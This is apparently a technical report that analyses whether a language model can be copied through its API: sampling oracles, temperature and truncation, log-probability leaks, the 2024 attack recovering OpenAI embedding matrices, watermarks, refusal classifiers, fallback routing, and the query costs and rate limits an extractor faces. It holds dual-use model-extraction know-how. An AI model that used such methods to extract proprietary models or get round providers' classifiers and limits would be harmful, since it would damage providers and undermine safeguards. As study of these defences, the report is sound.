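| 1/2 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.366, 0.269, 0.366 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 |
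| 0 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.022, 0.196, 0.783 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 |

In the model's column, the middle row is the average of the other two. In the other two columns, the middle row is not a linear combination of the outer rows, so the rank is 3. Truncation raises the rank here because the server drops different tokens after different prefixes.

This calculation covers a single next token. Over longer continuations the rank can rise further, because the server rescales after every token by a factor that depends on the prefix. Liu and Moitra's theorem still applies to the changed distribution at whatever rank it has, but that rank may not be small.

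Golowich and colleagues' guarantee assumes that log-probabilities have low rank, so it is less affected by temperature. Changing the temperature divides every log-probability by τ and adds a constant for each prefix, which raises the rank by at most one. Truncation is a bigger problem because it sets some probabilities to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no low-rank table can approximate.

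### Undoing a known temperature

A copier who knows the temperature can reverse it. If q_i is the probability of token i in the replies, the model's own probability is

p_i = q_i^τ / Σ_j q_j^τ

For the column at temperature 1/2, the copier takes the square root of each entry and rescales to recover 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. This correction works with Liu and Moitra's procedure because their copier estimates one next-token distribution at a time and can correct each estimate before storing it.

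Estimating the probability of a rare token takes many draws, especially at low temperatures. Estimating the probability of "rice" to within about 10% takes about 9,900 draws at temperature 1. At temperature 1/2, "rice" appears once in about 5,500 draws, and the same precision takes about 139,000 draws, even though taking the square root halves the relative error. At temperature 0.1, it would appear about once in 3 × 10^18 draws.

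At temperature 0, the server always picks the most likely token, so the copier learns only which token that is. Sometimes that is enough. In the version of noisy parity where the user types the 40 bits and the model replies with the label, temperature 0 removes the 10% noise, so the copier needs 40 requests instead of 600 to find the secret subset. The copier would still need ordinary draws to learn how noisy the model is.

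The copier must know the temperature τ to use the formula. The copier can't infer τ from replies to a single prefix, because any set of frequencies fits any positive temperature with a suitable choice of the model's probabilities. If the server also truncates, the copier can recover only the ratios between the kept tokens' probabilities.

### What the providers accept

Anthropic has withdrawn these settings in stages. Its *Release Notes* for August 2025 told customers of Claude Opus 4.1 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. The same rule applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

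Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, was the first to reject non-default values outright. In its Ruby library reference from that month, Anthropic set out the rule for models released after Opus 4.6:

- a temperature of 1.0 is accepted, and any other value returns an error;
- a top-p of 0.99 or more is accepted, and any lower value returns an error;
- any value of top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens, returns an error.

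Anthropic repeated the restriction when it launched Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and warned in October that code written for Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5 because of it. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Opus 5, most of the company's software libraries still define the settings for older models, so a program that uses them may look correct until the API rejects its request. Version 1.0 of the Python library removes them.

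| Models | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Either one, but not both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Non-default values still accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5; Claude Sonnet 5 | Non-default values return an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Non-default values can return an error |
| OpenAI's chat endpoint | Temperature from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0 to 1, but support varies by model |

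The entry for Sonnet 4.6 is an inference from a November note in which Anthropic says the model's text may lack its watermark when a request uses non-default values.

OpenAI warns that support for settings can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models", and refers developers to its reasoning guide for the current restrictions. A model such as GPT-6 Astra may therefore not accept every value in the table's ranges.

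OpenAI has also deprecated its seed setting, which was meant to make repeated requests return the same result but did not guarantee it. A copier estimating probabilities would have left it unset anyway, because the proofs require independent draws.

Resellers can treat the settings differently. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. A copier who asked for temperature 1/2 there would get replies at the default temperature, without an error. If the copier then took square roots to undo the temperature of 1/2, the four-token recipe distribution would be wrong by 0.189.

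### Does a fixed default bring the API closer to the oracle?

In principle, fixing the temperature at 1 gives the copier what the theorem requires. Anthropic's documented default is 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But a copier could already choose 1.0 before the restriction, so the restriction only removes other temperatures, including 0, which makes noisy parity so easy.

We also can't infer from a fixed temperature whether the server truncates the distribution. Anthropic says that it accepts a top-p of 0.99 or more "for backwards compatibility". The server might apply the client's value, ignore it and sample from the full distribution, or truncate every customer's replies at a value of its own.

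If the server truncated at 0.99 for everyone, it would cut at most 1% of the probability at each step, which could still be 100 times the allowance. If it cut the full 1% every time, the distance from the model's own distribution would be 0.634 after 100 tokens and more than 0.9999 after 1,000.

A provider has a good reason to truncate. If a model gives nonsense tokens a total probability of 0.1% at each step, about 63% of its 1,000-token replies will contain at least one. Customers used to be able to remove such unlikely tokens themselves, which Anthropic describes as the purpose of its top-k setting. When customers can no longer do this, the provider may do it for them, or it may have trained the model until these tokens are so improbable that truncation would barely matter. In the second case, the copier loses little whether or not the provider truncates. No one outside Anthropic knows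 which is true for Claude.

Samples alone give a copier only weak evidence of whether the server truncates the model's distribution. If 10,000 replies to one prompt start with only a dozen different tokens, and another 10,000 add no new ones, then all other first tokens probably have a total probability below 0.0003 in the server's output. That result is equally consistent with a truncated fat tail and an untruncated thin one.

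A fixed default keeps careless copiers from distorting their samples, but it doesn't show that the samples come from the model's own distribution. To check that, copiers need some other information about the probabilities.

### How log-probabilities help

Some APIs report log-probabilities with the reply. On OpenAI's chat endpoint, for models that support it, a client can request the log-probability of every token in the visible reply and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If "flour" has a probability of 0.70, the API reports −0.357, the natural logarithm of 0.70, in one request. A copier who estimated that probability by counting replies would need 2,100 draws for a standard error of 0.01. A 100-token reply also comes with figures for 100 successive prefixes. The list has one entry for each output token, so it shows where the tokens begin and end, which the text alone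 does not.

Reported probabilities come close to an exact conditional probability oracle, but the copier can't choose the continuation. The API reports only the tokens that the model wrote and the few most likely alternatives. A list of 20 alternatives covers about one in 7,600 tokens of a 151,643-token vocabulary. "Guilty" would not be on the list after "two cups of", so Liu and Moitra's algorithm would still lack most of the probabilities for its extended and spliced prefixes. OpenAI also says that the server may return fewer tokens than the client requested.

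The copier can at least work out how much probability is missing. If the 20 reported probabilities add up to 0.97, the other 151,623 tokens share the remaining 0.03. A copy that assigned those tokens zero probability would be off by 0.03 at that step, which is 300 times the allowance.

If a server reported probabilities for a model with hidden reasoning, it would return P(y | x, r), the probability after one particular reasoning text, not P(y | x), the average over possible reasoning texts. In the holiday example, the reported probability of "Pack" as the first word would be 0.1 after beach reasoning and 0.9 after ski reasoning, never the true 0.18.

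The copier can recover the 0.18 by repeating the request and averaging the reported probabilities, since beach reasoning comes up nine times in ten. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 576 requests this way, compared with 1,476 for counting how often "Pack" appears. A plain average doesn't work for the second word. Any one reply would report the probability of "skis" after "Pack" as 0 or 1, and the copier would have to average over only the replies that began with "Pack".

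Log-probabilities could also expose hidden truncation if the server computed them before truncating. Suppose the server reported a probability of 0.004 for some token, and the token never appeared in 10,000 replies to the same prompt. Without truncation, the token should appear about 40 times, so its absence would show that the server was truncating. Comparing reported probabilities with observed frequencies in this way would also reveal an undisclosed temperature. OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions of the two log-probability options at which stage the server computes the figures.

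### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models in 2024

Reported probabilities also reveal information about a model's internals. The last step of a typical language model uses a matrix to turn a hidden vector of d numbers into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is much larger than d. Once a copier has collected the full logits for d suitable prefixes, the logits for any further prefix are a weighted sum of those already collected. The copier can find d, which providers often keep secret, by counting the prefixes needed to reach that point.

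In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used typical API access to recover this last matrix from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. The hidden dimensions were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They describe their attack as the first to extract precise, nontrivial information of this kind from production models.

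They recovered the matrix only up to symmetries. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the hidden vector and its inverse to the matrix leaves every logit unchanged, so a copier cannot tell the two versions apart by querying the API.

Carlini and colleagues obtained a small part of the model precisely, but that matrix can't generate text by itself, because everything that turns a prefix into a hidden vector stays on the provider's servers. This is very different from a stealing guarantee such as Liu and Moitra's theorem, in which the copier gets no weights but can generate texts with nearly the right probabilities.

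The attack confirms a simpler property related to the low-rank property that Golowich and colleagues rely on. If a model computes logits from a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers, its table of next-token logits has rank at most 1,024, no matter how many prefixes a copier tries.

### What a copier can see now

OpenAI's chat reference gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo. On the remaining chat models, the limit of 20 tokens per position makes the linear algebra much harder. The copier can't detect a rank above 20 from 20 logits, and the listed tokens change with the prefix, so the columns do too. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm also requires choosing the tokens, which the copier can't do.

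The full list of request settings in Anthropic's April 2026 Ruby API reference has no option for log-probabilities, so a copier of Claude has to estimate every probability by counting replies. This limits the copier to the weaker of the two oracles, and Golowich and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

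## Watermarks, refusals and model switches

A copier who estimates probabilities by counting replies needs the server to draw each reply with fresh randomness and to use the same model every time. Since August 2026, a secret key has influenced which words Claude outputs. A request to one Claude model can also return a refusal or an answer from a different model.

### Choosing a token by tournament

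A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a detector can find if it has the right key. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbots. The method leaves the model alone and changes only how the server picks each token:

1. The server combines the secret key with the last four tokens to compute a seed.
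2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. The server draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them at random.
4. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score goes through to the next round. A coin flip settles ties.
5. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

Suppose two tokens, A and B, each have a probability of 0.5, and the seed gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. In a one-round tournament, the server draws two candidates. Both are A a quarter of the time, both are B a quarter of the time, and half the time there is one of each and A wins. The server therefore outputs A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25.

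For any number of tokens, let Z be the total probability of those with a score of 0. One round changes a probability p to p(1 + Z) if the token's score is 1, and to pZ if it is 0. In his slides on Claude's watermark, Raschka (2026) uses four words that could follow "The weather today is cold and". Applying the rule to his probabilities and scores gives:

| Word | Scores | Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
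|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.627 | 0.824 |
| overcast | 0, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.079 |
| gloomy | 0, 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| cloudy | 1, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

After three rounds, the total variation distance from the model's distribution is 0.324. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds.

They nevertheless call this version of the method "non-distortionary", because the changes cancel out across seeds. A and B are equally likely to get the scores 1 and 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. The probability of A is then 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.5 respectively, which averages 0.5. The words in a long text are chosen after thousands of different four-token contexts, so no word is favoured overall.

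A copier who repeats one prefix gets the same four tokens, and therefore the same seed, every time. In the one-round example, the frequency of A settles at 0.75, which is off by 0.25, and more draws only make the copier more confident in that wrong value. The error is 2,500 times the allowance of 0.0001 per token.

More rounds make the problem worse. If A has probability p, two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which starts at 50%. Each round lowers the average of p(1 − p) by half the average of p²(1 − p)². After 30 rounds, averaged over seeds, two draws with the same seed would differ at most about 10.5% of the time, and A's probability would be at least 0.39 away from its true value of 0.5.

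The watermark has less effect on predictable text. With two possible tokens, one round shifts their probabilities by p(1 − p), so a probability of 0.999 shifts by about 0.001, which is still ten times the allowance. The shift falls to 0.0001 only when the likelier token's probability reaches about 0.9999.

### Whether the server remembers earlier requests

The same four-token context can also recur within one reply, and repeating the same bias each time can trap the model in a loop. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use repeated context masking. The server keeps a list of the contexts it has already watermarked, and when one recurs, it samples the next token normally.

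A setting, K, determines how far back the list goes. At K = 1, which Dathathri and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the server clears the list after each reply, so a copier who sends the same prompt 1,600 times gets 1,600 first tokens with the same bias. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge "some reduction to inter-response diversity" at this setting.

If the list covered the last K replies and only the copier were sending requests, the server would watermark the first token of one reply in every K and sample the others normally. The error in the one-round example would be 0.25/K, so K would have to be at least 2,500 to keep it within the allowance. If the list also covered other customers' replies, K would have to be larger, because those replies would push the copier's context off the list sooner.

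Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that no watermark can exactly preserve the model's distribution across many replies when key collisions occur. A key collision occurs when the server uses the same combination of secret key and context twice. With four-token contexts and a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, each secret key has about 5 × 10^20 possible contexts, but a copier who repeats a prefix causes a collision on the second request.

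Some older watermarks would be even worse for a copier. Wu and colleagues point out that two of them are deterministic once the key is fixed, so the first token after a given prompt is always the same. SynthID-Text, by contrast, still draws its candidates at random.

A provider could avoid collisions by using a new secret key for each reply, but a detector would then have to try every key. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts with one key, it would flag about 63% of them with 100 independent keys. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must be limited.

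### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text and says that the key and "a few words that come before" determine which word the model should pick. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, whose marking rules took effect on 2 August, and applies it worldwide because the company cannot yet reliably limit it to one region. Other developers have signed the same EU code of practice and are due to add their own watermarks.

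Anthropic compares its method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. If players start at a random digit and read their rolls from there, the game is as random as usual. A copier who repeats a prefix is more like someone who starts every game at the same digit and so gets the same rolls.

New models carry the watermark from launch. On 3 November, Anthropic extended it to Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now includes models as old as Claude Opus 3. The watermark applies to the API and to the versions of Claude sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On some older models, text may lack the watermark if the client changes the temperature or truncation settings, but those changes also distort the distribution.

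Neither the explainer nor the help page states the number of rounds, the number of preceding words, or whether masking carries over from one request to the next. If Anthropic uses K = 1, as in most of Google DeepMind's experiments, repeated requests would give biased estimates. With a long enough memory, the estimates could be nearly unbiased.

The published quality tests do not rule out a bias that appears only when someone repeats a prompt hundreds of times. In a live test of about 20 million Gemini replies, Dathathri and colleagues found that the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and ordinary replies, and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic also reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. But users rate replies one at a time, so such a bias would not lower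 their ratings.

Noisy parity shows how badly a shared seed could distort the samples. Suppose the user types the 40 bits, the model replies with the label, and the chat template ends in at least four fixed tokens. The label then follows the same four tokens in all 600 requests, so the seed never changes. With enough rounds, the tournament settles on one label for each test string. There is an 80% chance that the labels come back without noise, and the copier finds the secret subset at once. Otherwise the seed favours one label so strongly that every request returns it, and the copier learns nothing from more requests.

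A copier could try to learn the watermarked distribution instead of the model's own. If the key stays fixed and there is no masking, the server samples independently from one fixed distribution for each prefix, so the API is a conditional sampling oracle for the watermarked distribution. Liu and Moitra's theorem would apply if that distribution had low rank, but the tournament tends to raise the rank. One round multiplies p by Z, and both can vary with the prefix, which can raise the rank from 2 to 3, just as a temperature of 1/2 can. Further rounds can raise it again, and prefixes with different last four tokens get different scores.

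Masking also makes the server treat a submitted prefix differently from the same text written by the model. In SynthID-Text, the list of used contexts starts empty with each request and excludes the client's text. If the model writes a four-token phrase twice in one reply, the server watermarks the token after the first occurrence but not the token after the second. If a copier instead submits everything through the second occurrence as a prefix, the server watermarks the next token.

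### Prefixes that Claude does not answer

A model can generate a refusal, which a conditional sampling oracle would return like any other continuation. But Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that look for prohibited topics and can stop a request before the model has written anything. A refusal produced this way is not a draw from the model's distribution.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five refusal categories. Claude Fable 5.1 can return any of them, while the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 cover only cybersecurity, according to an Anthropic migration guide.

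| Category | Requests it covers | Billed if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other prohibited uses | No |

The last two categories billed before output, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction, are the most relevant to copying. But a copier who only wants to know which word follows "two cups of" is not asking for Claude's reasoning or for help with training a model, so the published descriptions don't cover most of the queries in the proofs. For every category except reasoning_extraction, Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger a refusal. Nobody outside the company knows how the classifiers treat the gibberish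 prefixes that Liu and Moitra's algorithm submits.

The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a secondary account of the launch, reports that classifiers sent fewer than 5% of sessions to another model on average. That figure describes ordinary customers, and a copier's prefixes could trigger the classifiers much more or much less often.

If a model refuses before any output, the copier gets no row for that prefix or for longer prefixes that begin the same way. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that refusals will continue until they reset the context, which means sending a different prefix.

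These refusals are a limited problem for a copier who wants to reproduce the service instead of the model. If the classifier judges only the prompt, and the copier records "refused" as the reply, every refused prompt has the same row in the table of replies, with all its probability on that one reply. Adding this row raises the table's rank by at most one.

A classifier can also stop a reply partway through, so that the refusal depends on what the model happened to write. If a classifier stops 2% of the replies to some message and the copier discards them, the distribution of completed replies is at a total variation distance of 0.02 from the model's distribution. Top-p truncation changes the distribution in the same way, but it removes single tokens rather than whole replies.

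### Answers from a fallback model

In Anthropic's apps, a refused request to Claude Fable 5 goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees a notice. The API returns the refusal by default, but developers can opt in to having the server send the request to another model. Fable 5.1 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a copier can tell which replies came from a fallback model.

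If a classifier stops Fable partway through a reply, the result depends on how the client asked to receive it:

- With streaming, where the text arrives as the model writes it, the client keeps Fable's opening and the fallback model continues from there. The complete text is a draw from neither model.
- Without streaming, the server removes Fable's opening and the fallback model answers from the beginning.

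Fallback can also make one draw depend on another. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later requests in that conversation that allow fallback straight to the model that answered. Anthropic identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its text. A copier who sends the same message repeatedly would probably match the stored hash.

Suppose a classifier stops 2% of Fable's replies to a message, and a copier with fallback switched on sends that message 1,600 times within an hour, one request after another. On average, the first stopped reply would be the 50th, and nearly all later replies would come from the fallback model, Opus. A copier who did not check the model names would mostly be estimating Opus's probabilities. Anthropic calls the routing "best-effort", so the server might try Fable again at any time.

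Both problems disappear if the copier leaves fallback off, but the refused prefixes then go unanswered.

### The safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards was hidden from users. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as designing a distributed training system, without telling the user or switching to another model. Users could see the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation.

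A hidden change of this kind is worse for a copier than a refusal. The copier can easily count refusals and set them aside, but a weakened reply looks like any other, so the copier would include it in the estimates. Legitimate researchers had the same problem, since they could not tell whether a poor answer was due to the model's limits or the safeguard.

After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in its notes for 11 June, two days after launch. The apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model, while the API refuses them and gives a reason. Anthropic also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so which prefixes Claude refuses can change from week to week.

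### Testing which model is answering

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether APIs serve the models they advertise. They ran the published weights themselves, sent the same prompts to their own copy and to the API, and measured whether the API's replies resembled their copy's replies as closely as their copy's replies resembled each other. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their best test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, 77.4% of the time.

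In the summer of 2024, researchers tested commercial APIs serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the 31 endpoints returned text from a different distribution than Meta's released weights produce. The test does not show why. A provider might have compressed the weights to save money, used other settings or made a mistake.

A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways of catching a provider that secretly swaps models. It found that tests based only on text have limited power against subtle substitutions. Log-probabilities give stronger evidence where an API reports them. Price and colleagues showed, by repeating requests to Qwen models, that even an honest server is not perfectly consistent.

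Switches can also be accidental. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer contexts. In the worst hour, on 31 August 2025, it affected 16% of that model's requests. Follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong servers, so the errors came in clusters. Even if the wrong servers' next-token distribution differed from the right one by only 0.01, a 16% share would shift the average by 0.0016, or 16 times the allowance.

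These tests can detect large changes, but a copier could not use them to confirm that an API meets the conditions of the proof. For a token with a probability of 0.5, reducing the standard error to 0.00005 takes 100 million draws after a single prefix. A private model also has no published weights to compare with, so anyone outside the company can at most compare today's replies with last month's.

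### A fixed name does not fix the output

Developers can reduce the risk of an unexpected update by requesting a particular version. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, for example, includes a date, so a newer Sonnet does not replace the old one without the developer changing the name. The name does not guarantee, however, that everything around the weights stays the same. Anthropic changed how several existing models respond in 2026:

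| When | Models | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Requests about frontier AI development began to trigger a visible fallback instead of a hidden reduction in effectiveness |
| 3 November | Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic added the watermark |
| After the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic added the watermark |

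The last date is inferred from an earlier copy of Anthropic's watermark table, which already included Fable 5.2 but did not yet list a text watermark for those four models.

The watermark added in November affected the 4.5 models, which come closest to the oracle because of their prefill. A copier who collected replies from Opus 4.5 throughout that month would have estimated some probabilities without the watermark and others with it, so the products in Liu and Moitra's procedure could have mixed two distributions. The copier would have had some warning, because Anthropic had said in August that it was working on watermarks for older models.

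Anthropic's list of refusal categories has also grown. An earlier guide named three, a later page added frontier_llm, and the current page also includes general_harms. The older pages may have been incomplete, so the longer list does not prove that the classifiers became stricter as it grew.

### Changing the output to spoil a copy

A provider can also alter its model's replies on purpose so that they make poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Before choosing each token, the server uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate how much training on that token would hurt such a model. It then shifts probability toward the harmful tokens:

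q_i = p_i·e^(λd_i) / Σ_j p_j·e^(λd_j)

Here p_i is the model's probability for token i at temperature 1, d_i is the estimated harm to the copy, and λ sets the strength. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and λd is 0.2 for one and −0.2 for the other. Their probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, so the distance from the model's distribution is 0.10, about 1,000 times the allowance.

The shift does not cancel out across contexts as a watermark's does, because the server always favours tokens predicted to harm the copy. This also makes the provider's own output somewhat worse. At λ = 0 the method has no effect, and a larger λ does more damage to the copy but makes the original model more likely to choose tokens that would otherwise be unlikely. Savani and colleagues measured this trade-off on maths problems, where a wrong step can spoil the answer.

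A stealing guarantee could in principle survive this defence, as it could survive a fixed watermark, if the server always uses the same λ and stand-in and the rank stays low enough. The copy would then match the service's answers and accuracy. The defence therefore works because ordinary distillation trains a neural network on a limited number of samples, and the network does not reproduce their distribution exactly.

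The logarithm of q_i is the logarithm of p_i plus λd_i, minus a constant for each prefix. If the table of harm estimates d has rank e, the rank of the log-probabilities therefore rises by at most e + 1. Golowich and colleagues' guarantee might tolerate this change if an API reported the log-probabilities it needs.

No major provider appears to have said publicly that it uses antidistillation sampling. Anthropic describes the new safeguards in Fable 5's system card as classifiers, including one for distillation attempts. Its help page says that it bills for requests blocked by its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers. The API guide says the same of bio, reasoning_extraction and frontier_llm, so the distillation classifier is probably reasoning_extraction, which openly refuses the request and does not alter the reply.

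The best evidence of a hidden change meant to hinder copying is still the Claude Code leak that Libon and colleagues cite. The leak concerned the prompt, not the sampling rule.

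## Rate limits, prices and the number of queries needed

A copier also has to pay for the queries and get them answered in a reasonable time. Liu and Moitra's bound is polynomial in the rank S, the vocabulary size O, the text length T and 1/η, where η is the permitted error. They do not state the exponents, so the bound does not show whether anyone could afford the attack.

For texts of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a rank of 100 and an error of 0.1, S × O × T / η is 10^10. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic, so ten billion one-token replies would cost $200,000. If the algorithm needed the square of that number of queries, the replies would cost $2 quadrillion. The cube is 10^30 queries. All three numbers are polynomial in these parameters and tiny compared with the 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens.

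### A bill for ordinary text

At each of the 100 positions, the copier keeps up to 100 spanning prefixes and extends each with all 100,000 tokens, which makes 10^9 prefixes. For each prefix, the copier estimates the next-token distribution by counting replies. In the worst case, getting within total variation distance ε of a distribution over O tokens takes on the order of O/ε² draws, or about 10^9 for 100,000 tokens and an ε of 0.01. The total is roughly 10^18 queries. If the copier cuts every reply off after one token, the output costs about $20 trillion.

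Most of the simplifications in this estimate favour the copier. An error of 0.01 per token can add up to a total variation distance of 1 over 100 tokens, so the copier would spend $20 trillion without getting any guarantee. Reducing the total to 0.1 takes an error of 0.001 per token, which needs 100 times as many draws and costs $2 quadrillion. Lemma 4.6 is stricter, because with an ε of 0.01 it requires estimating each probability to within 10^−8. That would take about 2.5 × 10^15 draws for a token with a probability of 0.5.

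The estimate also leaves out the spliced prefixes and the cost of input tokens. Telling 100 independent rows apart takes at least 100 continuations, and with 50 tokens left on average, that adds about 5,000 spliced prefixes for each of the 10^9. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so sending a 50-token prefix costs ten times as much as receiving one token back. Because Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, the copier would also pay for reasoning tokens on every query.

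Other assumptions inflate the figure. The formula O/ε² is only a rough guide, and even when all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, an average error of 0.01 takes about 160 million draws, which cuts the bill to about $3 trillion. Real next-token distributions are much more concentrated. If 100 tokens had nearly all the probability after every prefix, about a million draws would be enough, and the bill would fall to $20 billion. A copier who also extended prefixes only with those 100 tokens would query a million prefixes instead of a billion and pay $20 million.

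That last shortcut loses the guarantee, because skipping tokens distorts the copy in the same way as top-p truncation. The copier also can't assume that distributions are concentrated after gibberish, where the model may spread its probability widely.

A copier would gain more from seeing the probabilities of all 100,000 possible next tokens than from any shortcut. OpenAI's chat endpoint lists at most 20. With the full list, the copier could replace a billion draws with one request, and the output for the 10^9 prefixes would cost $20,000.

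None of these figures is a lower bound. They price one algorithm, and a different one might need far fewer queries.

### Where copying becomes affordable

The count above is S × T × O prefixes times O/ε² draws. To keep the error over the whole text at η, the copier needs an ε of η/T, so the number of queries becomes

S × T³ × O² / η²

Doubling the length of the texts multiplies the cost of the copy by eight, and cutting the vocabulary to a tenth of its size divides the cost by 100. The table applies this formula with an η of 0.1 to hypothetical models that accept any prefix. The times assume 15,000 requests a minute, the highest limit that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra.

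| What the model writes | Alphabet | Length | Rank | Queries | Output at $20 per million | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, in tokens | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 10^20 | $2 quadrillion | 13 billion years |
| The same text, in bytes | 257 | 450 | 100 | 6 × 10^16 | $1.2 trillion | 8 million years |
| A plan with steps from a list of 100 commands | 100 | 20 | 10 | 8 × 10^10 | $1.6 million | 10 years |
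| A 10-digit code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10^8 | $2,000 | 5 days |
| Noisy parity | 2 | 41 | 2 | 5.5 × 10^7 | $1,100 | 3 days |

The byte row assumes the rank stays at 100, but converting tokens to bytes can raise it greatly. All the rows leave out the cost of input, reasoning and spliced prefixes, so the last two could cost many times more, though a small company could still afford them. The general algorithm assumes nothing about the model except its rank, so for noisy parity it needs about 90,000 times as many queries as the 600-request attack.

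### Request, token and spending limits

Providers limit how fast a customer can use a model, partly to prevent abuse and partly to share capacity.

| Provider | What it limits | Limits apply to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens per minute, tokens waiting in the batch queue, monthly spending | Organisation and project |
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, monthly spending | Organisation |
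| Google | Requests and input tokens per minute, requests per day, spending over any ten minutes | Project |

The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Rate limits* as it stood in September 2026. A customer who has paid $1,000 in total moves automatically to the top tier, which allows up to $200,000 of usage a month and, for GPT-6 Astra, 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute. OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow, and advises customers above a million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, going from one million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours.

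For a copier, the spending limit is the tightest of these. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A query with a 50-token prefix, 100 reasoning tokens and a one-token answer would cost about half a cent, so the copier would reach the $200,000 monthly limit after about 36 million queries. The request limit would allow 648 million queries in a 30-day month. Copying a model that writes 10-digit codes would therefore take almost three months under the spending limit, compared with five days under the request limit.

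OpenAI charges half price for its batch interface, which is for work that can wait and has its own limit. Customers in the top tier can have up to 15 billion GPT-6 Astra input tokens waiting at once, enough for 300 million queries with 50-token prefixes. But the copier would reach the monthly spending limit after about 72 million of these queries.

Anthropic has three customer tiers (Start, Build and Scale) and negotiates custom limits with some customers, according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that capacity refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second. Each tier has a monthly spending cap.

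Google shows developers their current Gemini limits in AI Studio, its developer console. It also limits spending over a rolling ten-minute window, depending on the customer's billing history and tier. In a forum post, *Low rate limits batch embeddings Tier 3*, one customer reported a batch queue of a billion tokens for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This is one user's figure for an older model, but it suggests a limit of the same kind as OpenAI's.

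For ordinary text, the exact values hardly matter. At 15,000 requests a minute, 10^18 queries take 127 million years. Even if every request returned 128 replies, as OpenAI's old completion endpoint allowed, the queries would take about a million years.

### Checking who the customer is

All three companies set their limits per organisation or project, so somebody with a thousand accounts has a thousand times the quota. Providers therefore also check who their customers are.

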